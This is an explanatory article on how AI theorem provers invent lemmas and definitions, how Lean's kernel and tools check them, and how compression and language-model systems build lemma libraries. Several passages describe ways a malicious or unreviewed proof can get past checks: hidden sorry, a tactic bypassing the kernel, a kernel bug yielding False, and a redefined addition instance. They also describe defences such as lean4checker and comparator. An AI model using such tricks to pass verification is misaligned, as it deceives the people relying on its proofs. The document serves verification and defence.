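# Checking the lemmas and definitions that AI provers invent

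## Lemmas, definitions and what a proof checker verifies

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Examples include Lean, Isabelle and Metamath, and AI systems mostly use Lean. De Moura (2026), its chief architect, notes in *Lean* that every AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs used Lean.

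Proving a hard theorem usually requires intermediate results, and those often need concepts that nobody has named yet. A lemma is a proved statement stored under a name so that later proofs can cite it. A definition gives a new name to an expression built from existing names. AI provers now write both, keep them in libraries and use them in further proofs, so a theorem can depend on concepts that no person chose or has ever looked at. The computer checks some of what one would want to know about such a concept, and people have to find out the rest.

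Most work in Lean starts from Mathlib, its main mathematical library, in which people review every contribution. De Moura says it has more than 2.2 million lines. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept contributions. By contrast, *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library for research in economics and computation that was written by language models. It has 986,391 lines, a little under half the length of Mathlib, and Garg says that much of the supporting code has not been validated by a human. An invented definition is one that an AI system wrote and that is not in the human-reviewed library the system started from.

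### An invented predicate

Suppose an AI system working on a problem about whole numbers invents a property called Zib. A number n is Zib when there is a number k with n = k + k. The system also records the lemma that the sum of two Zib numbers is Zib. The definition and lemma take a few lines in Lean.

```lean
def Zib (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem zib_add {m n : Nat} (hm : Zib m) (hn : Zib n) :
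    Zib (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, `Prop` is the type of statements, and `∃` means "there exists". Everything before `:= by` is the statement of the lemma, and everything after it is the proof. The two `obtain` lines use the hypotheses that m and n are Zib to get numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number that makes m + n Zib. It then uses `omega`, a program that settles simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers, to prove that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

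Unfolding a name means replacing it by the expression it stands for. With Zib unfolded, the lemma looks like this:

```lean
theorem unfolded {m n : Nat} (hm : ∃ k, m = k + k)
    (hn : ∃ k, n = k + k) : ∃ k, m + n = k + k := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The three lines of proof have not changed at all. Here the name saves some typing in the statement and does nothing else.

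The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages between this text and the verdict "proved". A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then a large program called the elaborator fills in everything the writer left implicit, such as the type of k and the meaning of +, and runs helpers like `omega`. Its output is a term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's core logic. In that logic, a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type.

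The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every inference and decides whether to accept the proof. According to Lean's manual, the kernel only checks terms. De Moura gives an example of a failed proof. He defines a number as odd if it has the form 2k + 1, then tries to prove that 3 is odd using k = 2. Lean rejects the proof because 2·2 + 1 is 5.

### What a prover can add, and what the kernel checks

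For a lemma, the kernel checks that the proof term has exactly the type that the statement expresses. However, a writer can put the keyword `sorry` in place of part of a proof, and Lean then assumes the missing part. The editor puts double blue check marks beside an accepted theorem, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these marks appear even when a lemma the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, contains `sorry`. In a library of machine-written lemmas that cite one another, the marks beside the final theorem are therefore not enough to show that its proof is complete.

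Lean treats definitions much like theorems. *Declarations*, in the manual for an older version of Lean, describes `theorem` as similar to `def` but for propositions, and `lemma` as another word for `theorem`. But a definition contains no claim, so there is much less to check. The kernel confirms that the expression on the right of `:=` is well formed and has the stated type. For a function that calls itself, the elaborator must also show that the calls end. The kernel does not check whether the name suits the expression. Adding a proper definition does not make any more statements in the old vocabulary provable, a property that logicians call conservativity.

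An axiom is a statement that the writer assumes without proof. The kernel checks only that it is a statement. In an extreme example from the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, one line declares `False` as an axiom, and the next uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. A hole left with `sorry` also appears in the list. Three entries are standard in Lean and harmless, but any other entry needs an explanation. The standard three let users treat equivalent propositions as equal, pick an element from any non-empty type, and identify related objects with each other.

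A tactic, such as `omega`, is a program that writes proof steps. Nobody has to check the tactic itself, because the kernel checks the proof term it produces. A bug in `omega` can make a valid proof fail, but the kernel will still reject an invalid one. However, Lean allows tactics and similar code to perform arbitrary actions, including bypassing the kernel and adding a theorem to the record without any check. A separate tool, lean4checker, catches this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel.

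The text `m + n` does not determine which operation + stands for, since numbers, matrices and functions all have an addition. Lean uses a type-class instance to supply the operation for a given type. The kernel checks an instance as it would any definition, so for + on numbers it checks that the operation takes two numbers and returns one, but not that the operation is addition. Notation never reaches the kernel, because the parser and elaborator translate it first.

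### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must be correct for us to rely on its acceptance of a proof. *Trust*, a guide for users of Lean, reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, who wrote the standard account of Lean's type theory. According to the list, users trust Lean's logic to be sound, meaning that it proves nothing false. They also trust the hardware and operating system, the kernel or whichever other program does the checking, and the elaborator, which must turn the text into the expression the writer intended.

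The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports one that Ramana Kumar discovered. The kernel skipped a check in an obscure part of the rules for data types, so a malicious program could get a proof of `False` accepted. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel in that release and told users who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

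Their broader answer is to have many checkers. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench, had 36 entries in late 2026, some of them variants of one program. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite and accepted all 150 valid ones. It took about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, and the fastest entry took about one. So a false proof could slip through, but the risk is small, and running a second or third checker takes little processor time. More checkers don't help with a definition that fails to capture the intended meaning, since all of them would accept it.

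How much of this matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems to be a precaution, since nobody has looked at what the code does. For such proofs it recommends the tool comparator. A person first writes a trusted file, called the challenge, that states the theorem without proving it. The AI system then submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that the theorem statement and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly, and runs the proof through several kernels. It also rejects any axiom that the challenge does not permit. It cannot rule out human error in the challenge.

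### Three places for an invented term

Whether anyone needs to know what Zib means depends on where it stands. Take a theorem that does not mention it:

```lean
theorem three_doubles (a b c : Nat) :
    ∃ k, (a + a) + (b + b) + (c + c) = k + k :=
  zib_add (zib_add ⟨a, rfl⟩ ⟨b, rfl⟩) ⟨c, rfl⟩
```

The proof cites the Zib lemma twice. The theorem's statement contains only numbers, addition and equality, so a reader can understand exactly what it means without having heard of Zib, and the kernel checks the proof. The theorem would still be true if the definition of Zib were odd or badly chosen. Garg's workflow depends on this. The proofs for one paper can exceed a hundred thousand lines, but a person reads only a compact file with the paper's own definitions and theorem statements.

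In `zib_add` the invented term is part of the statement. The lemma states that a sum of two Zib numbers is Zib, so a reader has to look up Zib to understand it, along with any other invented term that the definition of Zib might use. The statement vocabulary of a theorem is the full set of definitions reached this way, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. Garg reports that formalization errors are most common at this step, in the translation from intended statement to Lean statement. Comparator lets a challenge leave a definition blank for the solver to supply, in which case somebody has to read the solver's definition too.

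An invention can also sit in the surrounding code that decides how Lean reads a statement. Put this line above the definition of Zib:

```lean
instance : Add Nat := ⟨fun a _ => a⟩
```

It makes the addition of two natural numbers return the left one. The kernel accepts this because it is a valid function. The definition of Zib below it looks the same as before, but k + k now equals k, so every number is Zib and Lean will accept a proof that 3 is. Reading the theorem and its definitions, even carefully, would not reveal the problem. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference specifically recommends inspecting custom notation and type classes when in doubt. Comparator would catch the trick if the challenge came from a clean file that uses ordinary addition.

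### Safe, faithful, usable, readable

We can ask four separate questions about an invented concept: whether it is logically safe, whether it means what it seems to mean, whether others can build on it, and whether people can follow it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, and Zib is an example of this.

Zib as defined above is safe because it is an ordinary definition, and adding one cannot make a false statement provable. Suppose the AI system had attached the comment "n is even" but mistakenly written `∃ k, n = k + k + k`, which describes the multiples of three. That definition would be just as safe. The lemma `zib_add` would still hold, since the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three, and the proof above would work unchanged. So a definition can pass the kernel and support a true, sensible-looking lemma, yet not be faithful to its description.

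The original Zib is faithful but superfluous, because Mathlib already has the concept. The source shown in LeanSearch defines `Even a` as a = r + r for some r, and on the natural numbers the two definitions unfold to the same expression. Mathlib also has lemmas about `Even`. One is that n is even exactly when n leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. Another, which is stronger than `zib_add`, is that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd. Lean's simplifier applies this second lemma automatically to `Even`, but not to Zib. Anyone who builds on Zib must either prove these facts again or first prove that Zib and `Even` agree. Human contributors face the same problem. In a 2020 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, a user who had found three ways to say that a number is even wondered which one to use for the length of a list. Reid Barton replied that it ought to be `even`,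 since that already exists.

If the AI system supplies all the missing lemmas, `Zib` is safe, faithful and as usable as `Even`, at least for a machine, which can use any name equally well. A person still has to remember what `Zib` means because the name gives no hint, though this is only a small nuisance with one such name.

A readable name doesn't guarantee a correct definition. If the mistaken version with three k's had been named `IsEven`, fewer readers would have thought to check it. An axiom can also be readable and wrong. One stating that every number is Zib would be the easiest line in the file to understand, but it implies that 1 = k + k for some whole number k, and Lean can prove anything from that false equation.

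## Inventing abstractions by compressing programs and proofs

A system that invents its own concepts has to choose which of countless possible definitions to keep. One long-standing method is to take problems the system has already solved and look for the definition that shortens their solutions most. The result is an abstraction, a named and reusable piece of a program or proof, usually with parameters. Library learning means collecting such abstractions from solved problems to make later ones easier to solve.

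Most of the systems below date from before 2025, and their performance figures are outdated because provers built on large language models have surpassed them. They are still worth studying because their objective is an explicit formula, so we can work out exactly what it rewards and what it leaves out.

### When a name pays for itself

The expression `x*x + 1` has five tokens: x, *, x, + and 1. If a collection of programs contains it n times, with various one-token values in place of x, those copies take 5n tokens. If we instead name the expression f, the definition takes five tokens and each use takes two, one for f and one for its argument, for a total of 5 + 2n. Naming the expression makes the collection longer if there is only one use (seven tokens instead of five), but shorter from the second use on (nine tokens instead of ten for two uses, and 25 instead of 50 for ten).

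A call saves more tokens when its argument is longer, because x appears twice in the body. With a ten-token argument, the written-out expression has 23 tokens and the call has 11. A longer body also saves more at each use but fits fewer places, so the best abstraction is usually neither the largest pattern nor the most common one.

The compression score has to include the size of each definition. Otherwise the best-scoring library would store every solution whole under its own name, which would not help with new problems.

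### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning system built on this kind of count. The system writes programs from examples. In one task, it is given the pairs [1 2 3] → [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] → [8 6 8] and must find a program that doubles every number in a list. It starts with a base language of simple operations and, typically, 100 to 200 tasks of varying difficulty, then repeats three phases.

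In the waking phase, DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them. A neural network estimates which library functions a solution is likely to use, and the search tries programs in order of estimated probability until time runs out. The system keeps at most five programs for each task.

The first sleep phase, called abstraction, looks for new library functions. It often has to rewrite programs to expose a pattern they share. Suppose the waking phase has solved the doubling task and one that subtracts 1 from every number. In the base language both solutions are recursive loops, but where one has `(+ (car l) (car l))`, the other has `(- (car l) 1)`. Here `car l` is the first element of the list. DreamCoder rewrites the first program as a general loop applied to the function z ↦ z + z, and the second as the same loop applied to z ↦ z − 1. The system can then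 store the shared loop, which programmers know as `map`, the function that applies another function to every element of a list.

This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder represents them in a graph of about a million nodes, in which different rewritings share their common parts, and it builds the graph in minutes.

The second sleep phase, called dreaming, trains the neural network to predict the most probable program for each task. Some of the training data comes from tasks the system has already solved. The system generates the rest by assembling random programs from the library, running them, and treating their inputs and outputs as new tasks. One or two hundred real tasks would be too few to train the network, but the system can generate an unlimited number, and these become more varied as the library grows.

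The abstraction phase gives each candidate library D this score:

```text
log P[D] + max_θ ( Σ_x log Σ_ρ ( P[x|ρ] · max_ρ′ P[ρ′|D,θ] )
                   + log P[θ|D] − |θ|₀ )
```

- P[D] is the prior probability of the library. It is proportional to exp(−λ · S), where S is the total size of the functions in D and λ is a constant that sets the price of size.
- x runs over the tasks, and ρ runs over the programs that the waking phase kept for x.
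- P[x|ρ] measures how well ρ solves x. For list tasks it is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it does not.
- ρ′ runs over the refactorings of ρ, the programs that turn back into ρ when function bodies replace function calls.
- θ is a list of weights, one per library entry, and P[ρ′|D,θ] is the probability that a random program generator with those weights produces ρ′.
- P[θ|D] is a prior on the weights, and |θ|₀ is their number, so every new entry carries a fixed charge.

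Each piece added to a program multiplies its probability by a number no greater than 1, so long programs are improbable, and the negative logarithm of the probability behaves like a length. A high score means a small library and short solutions, each measured in the shortest form the library allows. The token example is the same calculation with every token counted equally.

Sorting shows how the abstractions build on one another. After six rounds, DreamCoder needed less than ten minutes of search to find a program that sorts a list. The program calls a learned function that returns the nth largest element of a list. That function calls two other library functions, one that finds a maximum and one that filters a list. Written out in the initial operations, the sorting program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷²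 years.

DreamCoder's library and network both contributed to its performance. In two domains, drawing pictures and building block towers, it learned to solve nearly all the held-out tasks, while versions missing one of the two components never passed 60%. In another experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than the basic operations of the 1959 programming language Lisp. In about five days on 64 processors, it solved 20 introductory programming exercises and rediscovered `map`, `fold` and other standard list functions. An earlier system with a simpler way of finding abstractions built a library of 14 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but could not solve the harder exercises. DreamProver, a language-model system, later applied the wake-sleep cycle to lemmas.

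### Stitch

The number of rewritings grows exponentially with the number of rewriting steps, so DreamCoder's method copes only with small collections of short programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a tool named Stitch that does without the rewriting. It builds a new function directly, from the outside in, and compares each unfinished version with the programs. Their example has three programs, with each operator written before its arguments:

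```text
λx. + 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
λxs. map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs
λx. * 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

One unfinished abstraction is `(+ 3 ??)`, where `??` marks a hole. It matches one expression in the first program, two in the second and one in the third. Three of these have 7 tokens each. The fourth, `(+ 3 x)`, has 3 and lies inside the larger match in the second program. No abstraction that begins this way can therefore save more than 24 tokens. If Stitch already has a complete abstraction that saves more, it discards this pattern and every abstraction that could be built by filling its hole. Otherwise it fills in more of the hole. Filling a hole can remove matches but never add any, so the limit never rises.

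In the example, the search finds `(+ 3 (* α β))`, which matches three places. The definition takes five tokens and each use saves two, so the net gain on this tiny collection is one token. Despite the pruning, Stitch finds the best abstraction under its objective, apart from a small technical exception that made no difference in the experiments.

Bowers and colleagues reran the abstraction step on solutions from DreamCoder's experiments. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per abstraction. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory, even though DreamCoder had eight processors and Stitch had one thread. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs as well as DreamCoder's or better in four of the five domains.

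Stitch was also tested on eight collections of 250 drawing and building programs, with average lengths between 76 and 189 tokens. It learned up to ten abstractions from 80% of each collection, and these made the remaining programs between 2.6 and 11.6 times shorter. The abstractions were therefore useful for programs that weren't used to choose them, though only within one kind of task. Stitch took at most 77 seconds per collection. DreamCoder found no abstractions in any of them, even with hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory.

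To run fast, Stitch matches programs as written, so it can miss patterns like `map` that only appear after rewriting. For this reason, DreamCoder sometimes compressed better in the list domain. A prototype applied one step of DreamCoder's rewriting before the Stitch search, which made it slower than Stitch alone. It recovered all five list functions in the test in about 50 minutes, while DreamCoder took more than two and a half days.

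### From programs to proofs

In 2010, *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions*, by Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, described a program that shortens the output of automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human help and often produce long, unreadable ones. The program treats a proof as just a collection of formulas and measures its size by the number of symbols. It finds the definition that reduces this count the most, applies it everywhere, and repeats the process until no definition reduces the count further.

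Suppose a proof consists of one term, f applied 16 times to a, which has 17 symbols. Defining d(X) as four applications of f to X takes eight symbols and shortens the term to d(d(d(d(a)))), which has five, for a total of 13. Using three or five applications in the definition instead would give a total of 14.

Vyskočil and colleagues ran the program on 7,807 proofs from TPTP, a standard collection of problems for automated provers. It finished 4,890 of them within a limit of 60 seconds per proof. The median proof kept 81% of its weight, and 135 proofs shrank to less than half. In the best result, a proof shrank from 2,277 symbols to 420.

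Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *REFACTOR*, trained a neural network to imitate human choices of lemma. They used the main library of Metamath, which contains theorems people thought worth storing and represents each proof as a tree of rule applications. They took a human proof that cites a stored theorem, replaced the citation with the theorem's full proof, and trained the network to mark which nodes of the enlarged tree came from the insertion. They kept the theorems used for testing out of the training data.

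The largest network marked every node correctly, and so recovered the human theorem exactly, in 19.6% of the test proofs; the smallest did so in 2.3%. Zhou and colleagues also collected the theorems that appeared most often in the expanded proofs, much as a compression method would. Only 1.7% of these were theorems that people had stored. The 19.6% is a share of test proofs and the 1.7% is a share of proposed theorems, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that frequency is a poor guide to what people choose to name.

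The network also proposed theorems that were not in the library. After removing invalid proposals and duplicates, Zhou and colleagues had 1,923 new theorems, 16 of them from unaltered human proofs. Rewriting the library with all 1,923 saved about 400,000 nodes, although the network's training had not rewarded compression. The 16 from human proofs were used an average of 733.5 times each, but one theorem accounts for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses, and two were never used.

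A better test is whether the new theorems help prove others. Zhou and colleagues trained an existing prover, Holophrasm, on the rewritten library. It then proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 after training on the original library, and 31% of the successful proofs used at least one new theorem. The frequency-based method raised the total only to 566.

### Why these abstractions are logically harmless

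All of these inventions are safe in the same sense as Zib, because anyone can eliminate them by substitution. In a program, replacing each call to a learned function with its body gives a program in the base language. In a proof, replacing each citation of an extracted theorem with the theorem's own proof gives a longer proof that doesn't use it. Each definition of Vyskočil and colleagues must also introduce a new symbol, use only existing symbols and the listed variables in its body, and not refer to itself.

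Compression can produce a proof that no ordinary checker accepts. Suppose one line says "a or b", the next says "not a", and the third concludes b. If d abbreviates "a or b", the first line becomes d, and the rule of inference no longer applies to it. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore interpret each step of a compressed proof as expanding the definitions, applying the original rule, and reapplying the definitions to the result.

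REFACTOR needs a check for a different reason, because its neural network can mark any set of nodes. A separate program tests whether the marked nodes form one connected piece in which every step has all its inputs. It then replaces the expressions at the edges with general variables and runs a proof verifier on the result. On unaltered human proofs, 22,017 predictions produced only 365 valid theorems, and 302 of those were just the entire proof that the network had received. Because of these checks, a poor network wastes computing time but cannot add a false theorem.

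Storing a lemma can lose some generality. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, analyse lemmas with slots for smaller proofs. When a stored lemma uses the same slot more than once, one statement has to fit all those positions. After expansion, each copy can be slightly different, so the expanded proof establishes a statement at least as general as the compressed one, and sometimes more general.

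Carrying out the substitution can be impractical. Wernhard and Zombori chose 17 Metamath theorems because they were small enough for their experiment, but the fully expanded proofs had a total size of 5 × 10²².

### What a good compression score leaves out

Vyskočil and colleagues read their compressed proofs and reported that "it is a mess". Most of the definitions the program found had little mathematical meaning, but there were some successes. In proofs about loops, a kind of algebraic structure, the program's first definition was the right inverse, the counterpart of 1/x, and it found the left inverse soon after. In another family of proofs, it picked out a term that specialists already considered important.

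They explain how this happens with a made-up example. In a theory with a single operation f, many lines of a proof have the form f(x,y) = f(z,u), which has seven symbols. A new predicate Q(x,y,z,u) with the same meaning has five. Q would shorten such lines by more than a quarter and score very well, but it contains no idea and hides the equals sign from the reader. A definition can also score well but be too big to take in. In their best-compressed proof, the first definition had a weight of 86 symbols and removed almost half the weight of the proof.

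Part of the trouble is that the score includes a penalty for writing a definition but none for learning it. Vyskočil and colleagues noticed that many definitions saved only one symbol per use but scored well because they were used often. They suggested an extra penalty for each new concept a reader has to learn. DreamCoder's objective has a fixed penalty for each library entry, but its drawing library still contained routines that Ellis and colleagues describe as possibly less interpretable, though useful for many tasks. Stitch gives its functions labels such as `fn_42`. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to replace these labels with descriptive names.

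Human libraries do not minimise length. Wernhard and Zombori calculated how much length each lemma saves in a Metamath collection of 27,233 theorems. If a lemma's proof has size s and k slots, each used once, and other proofs cite it r times, the saving is r(s − k) − s, so a lemma cited only once never saves anything. Of the lemmas cited at least once, 12% make the library longer and another 10% break even. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that the lemmas that break even serve to split long proofs into parts, but they leave open what the ones that add length are for.

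They also compared human and machine structure. Starting from the expanded proofs of the 17 theorems, their compression program produced a library of size 3,017, about 30% larger than the human version at 2,302. Of the formulas it found, 34% were also in Metamath's main library. When the program started from the human version instead, it compressed it further, to 1,831.

Some evidence supports using length as a guide. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) reports a test in which judges compared two refactorings for each of 19 programming problems. Their preferences matched a description-length objective better than the alternatives. However, there were only four judges, all of them the paper's own authors, though they did not see the scores. Picking the better of two finished refactorings is also much easier than inventing a readable one.

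*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the mathematics people value differs from other valid deductions because nested definitions and lemmas can compress it so well. It points to Mathlib, where the length of an expression with every name unfolded grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) concludes that AI systems that explore mathematics should look for compressible areas, since these are the most likely to be fruitful and explicable. This may well be right about where to look, but the definition with the highest score in such an area is not necessarily a good one, as Q shows.

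Recent AI-written proofs compress too little. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written Lean proofs with Mathlib. He estimated how much proving every repeated piece once and reusing it could shorten each proof, and how much of that saving the proof already achieves. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Automated tactics explain only part of the gap, since the figures were 55% and 86% among proofs that call none. Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would be without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

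## Lemma libraries grown by language-model provers

Compression finds patterns that already occur in finished proofs. Because it was trained on a great deal of mathematics, a language model can also propose lemmas that might help but appear in no stored proof. Provers built on language models grow their libraries by prompting a model for lemmas and keeping the ones that pass a set of checks. A proof assistant carries out only some of these checks, and the rest differ from system to system.

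These systems mostly store lemmas. A lemma's statement uses only names that already exist, so storing one cannot change what any other theorem means. The usual problems are that a lemma with a valid proof may be trivial, too specific to reuse, badly named, or a duplicate of something already in the library.

### LEGO-Prover

*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proves competition problems in Isabelle and keeps the lemmas it proves along the way. The system has three collections: lemmas with their proofs, requests (lemma statements that still lack a proof), and the problems themselves. For each item, a separate model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The system finds relevant lemmas by comparing embeddings and taking the closest matches.

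Two programs work on these collections at the same time. The prover attacks the problems, and the evolver extends the library. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to show that `log_a(a/b) + log_b(b/a)` is at most 0 whenever a ≥ b > 1. The prover goes through these steps:

1. It starts from a proof in ordinary language, written by a person or a language model. With x = ln a and y = ln b, the expression equals 2 − (x/y + y/x), so it is enough to show that x/y + y/x is at least 2.
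2. A language model rewrites the proof as short steps that resemble Isabelle code. It also writes requests for lemmas that might help, in this case x² + y² ≥ 2xy and x/y + y/x ≥ 2.
3. The system uses the requests and the formal problem statement to look up stored lemmas, and it puts four to six of them in the next prompt. Here it finds x² + y² ≥ 2xy.
4. The model writes a complete Isabelle file, with any lemmas it wants ahead of the main theorem. It proves x/y + y/x ≥ 2 as a new lemma by applying the stored one to √(x/y) and √(y/x).
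5. Isabelle checks the file. Where a step fails, the system tries 11 standard tactics and Sledgehammer, a tool that hands the goal to automated theorem provers. Lemmas that pass go into the library, and the statements of those that fail become requests.

Lemmas made this way tend to fit only the problem they came from, so the evolver tries to make them more widely useful. It picks one of the lemmas it has revised least, looks up related problems and requests, and prompts the model to do one of four things: isolate the lemma's key idea, replace specific numbers with variables, try a simpler or harder version, or change the number of dimensions. The evolver also tries to prove requests. Some requests are false, and no program can recognise every false statement, so the evolver can waste many attempts on them.

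Anything the evolver produces must have a proof that Isabelle accepts and text that is not too similar to a stored lemma's. A standard Python routine scores the similarity, with 1 meaning identical and a cut-off of 0.85.

A sample in the preprint *LEGO-Prover* (2023) shows why the proof check is necessary. The evolver starts from a correct lemma, which states that if a/b = c/d, then ad = bc. Its "generalised" version adds the assumptions a = xb and c = yd and concludes that xd = yb. This version is false, so Isabelle has to reject any proof of it. If a, b, x and y are all 1 and c and d are both 2, every assumption holds, but the conclusion becomes 2 = 1.

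The 2023 claims concerned miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formally stated competition problems divided into validation and test halves. Using GPT-3.5 and 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the validation half and 50.0% of the test half, compared with previous bests of 48.0% and 45.5%. However, the 57.0% pools two runs, one with human-written informal proofs and one with model-written ones. With only the model-written proofs, the system solved 45.5% of the test half, equal to the previous best. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that later provers reached 96% on miniF2F.

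The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. Only 10.8% came from the prover, while 51.1% were revisions of existing lemmas and 38.2% were answered requests. When Wang and colleagues ran the prover without the library on the validation half, its success rate after 100 attempts per problem was 50.4% instead of 55.3%, a difference of 12 problems. The gap had been only 3.3 percentage points after 50 attempts, and they took the increase as a sign that the library became more useful as it grew. The version without the library also lacked the evolver, so it made fewer calls to the language model.

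Wang and colleagues also read the 135 successful proofs from the validation half. Retrieved lemmas had helped in 24% of them. About half of these contained a copy of a retrieved lemma, and the others contained a new lemma modelled on one.

### DreamProver

In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed for a much smaller library of more general lemmas. They cite a re-examination of LEGO-Prover that found no clear benefit from LEGO-Prover's library at equal computing budgets. Their system works in Lean and alternates between wake and sleep phases, as DreamCoder does. It learns a separate library for each field of mathematics over five cycles, starting with no lemmas and typically 100 training problems.

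In the waking phase, a language model tries to prove each training theorem directly, with the current library in its prompt. If it succeeds, the system keeps the theorem to use in making new lemmas. If it fails, the model writes a proof sketch with `sorry` in place of a proof for every intermediate claim. Another prompt turns each claim into a separate theorem with the hypotheses it needs. Because this step can easily drop a hypothesis, the system checks that the extracted theorems complete the sketch. It can split hard claims again, up to three levels deep.

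In the sleeping phase, the system looks for lemmas that would help prove several of these theorems. The model describes each theorem in a few sentences, mentioning any well-known result that could help prove it. The system embeds these descriptions and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group theorems with related meanings. For each group, the model proposes general lemmas that would help prove the theorems in it.

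The system filters these proposals by structure. It turns each statement into a tree of operations and drops a proposal if its tree does not resemble that of any theorem in the group, or if its tree is only a few edits away from that of a stored lemma. The model must then prove whatever remains. When the library is full, the system deletes the lemmas that past waking phases used least. This keeps the library under 100 lemmas, few enough to include in every prompt, so DreamProver does not have to search for the relevant ones. The libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics ended up with 41, 75 and 39 lemmas.

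Zhang and colleagues mainly compare DreamProver with Hilbert, a prover that also splits theorems into subgoals but treats each theorem separately. They ran both systems on the same test problems with the same underlying models. The table gives the number of problems solved, with Hilbert's result before the arrow and DreamProver's after it.

| Underlying model | Inequalities (154) | Number theory (106) | Combinatorics (43) | All (303) |
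|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 89 → 104 | 16 → 37 | 17 → 26 | 122 → 167 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 → 91 | 18 → 41 | 18 → 25 | 107 → 157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 → 110 | 24 → 44 | 17 → 27 | 136 → 181 |

DreamProver solved the most problems in every field with every model. Zhang and colleagues report a 61% improvement, the average of 20% for inequalities, 114% for number theory and 50% for combinatorics. Number theory raises this average because Hilbert solved so few of those problems. Across all the problems in the table, DreamProver solved 38% more than Hilbert.

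The two systems differ in more than the library, though. Hilbert also uses a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, and Zhang and colleagues allowed Hilbert two levels of decomposition and DreamProver one. Removing the library is a better test of its effect. On the inequalities with GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver solved 104 problems with its library and 55 without it, so without the library it would have solved far fewer than Hilbert.

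The quality of the library also mattered. When the system built the library in a single pass instead of five cycles, the score fell to 76. When it also skipped the clustering, the library became too large and the score fell to 53, slightly worse than with no library. A variant that retrieved lemmas from a single-pass library, much like LEGO-Prover, solved 61.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two fields that Mathlib does not cover well, plane geometry and the theory of machine learning. In these fields they compared DreamProver only with plain language models, which had 32 attempts at each problem and the relevant axioms and theorems in the prompt. The plain models solved at most one of 19 olympiad geometry problems, and DreamProver solved seven or eight.

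With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver's proofs were half as long as Hilbert's, and it produced 48% fewer tokens. That figure excludes the tokens used to learn the library. When those are included, for 100 training problems in each field, the two systems used about the same number of tokens over the whole test. DreamProver would save tokens overall only if its library were then used for many more problems.

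### Lemmas for one problem, for translation and for Mathlib

Seed-Prover, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, collects the conjectures it has proved and chooses among them by difficulty and relevance. According to Zhang and colleagues, this pool does not carry over from one problem to the next. A conjecture needs only a proof to enter the pool, and the system considers usefulness only when selecting from it. Requiring only a proof seems sensible for such a short-lived pool, because an overly specialized or badly named lemma does no lasting harm.

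*Divide and Abstract* (Min and colleagues, 2026) uses learned abstractions for autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) explains why translation can require new concepts. The formula 1 + ⋯ + n = n(n+1)/2 can be translated almost symbol by symbol, but to state that every finite group of odd order is solvable, a system has to find the right definitions or even invent them. An invented definition can end up in the theorem's statement, where a proof check cannot catch a mistake in it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a follow-up by an overlapping team that moves from isolated statements to whole formal theories, where more statements would presumably depend on the same definitions.

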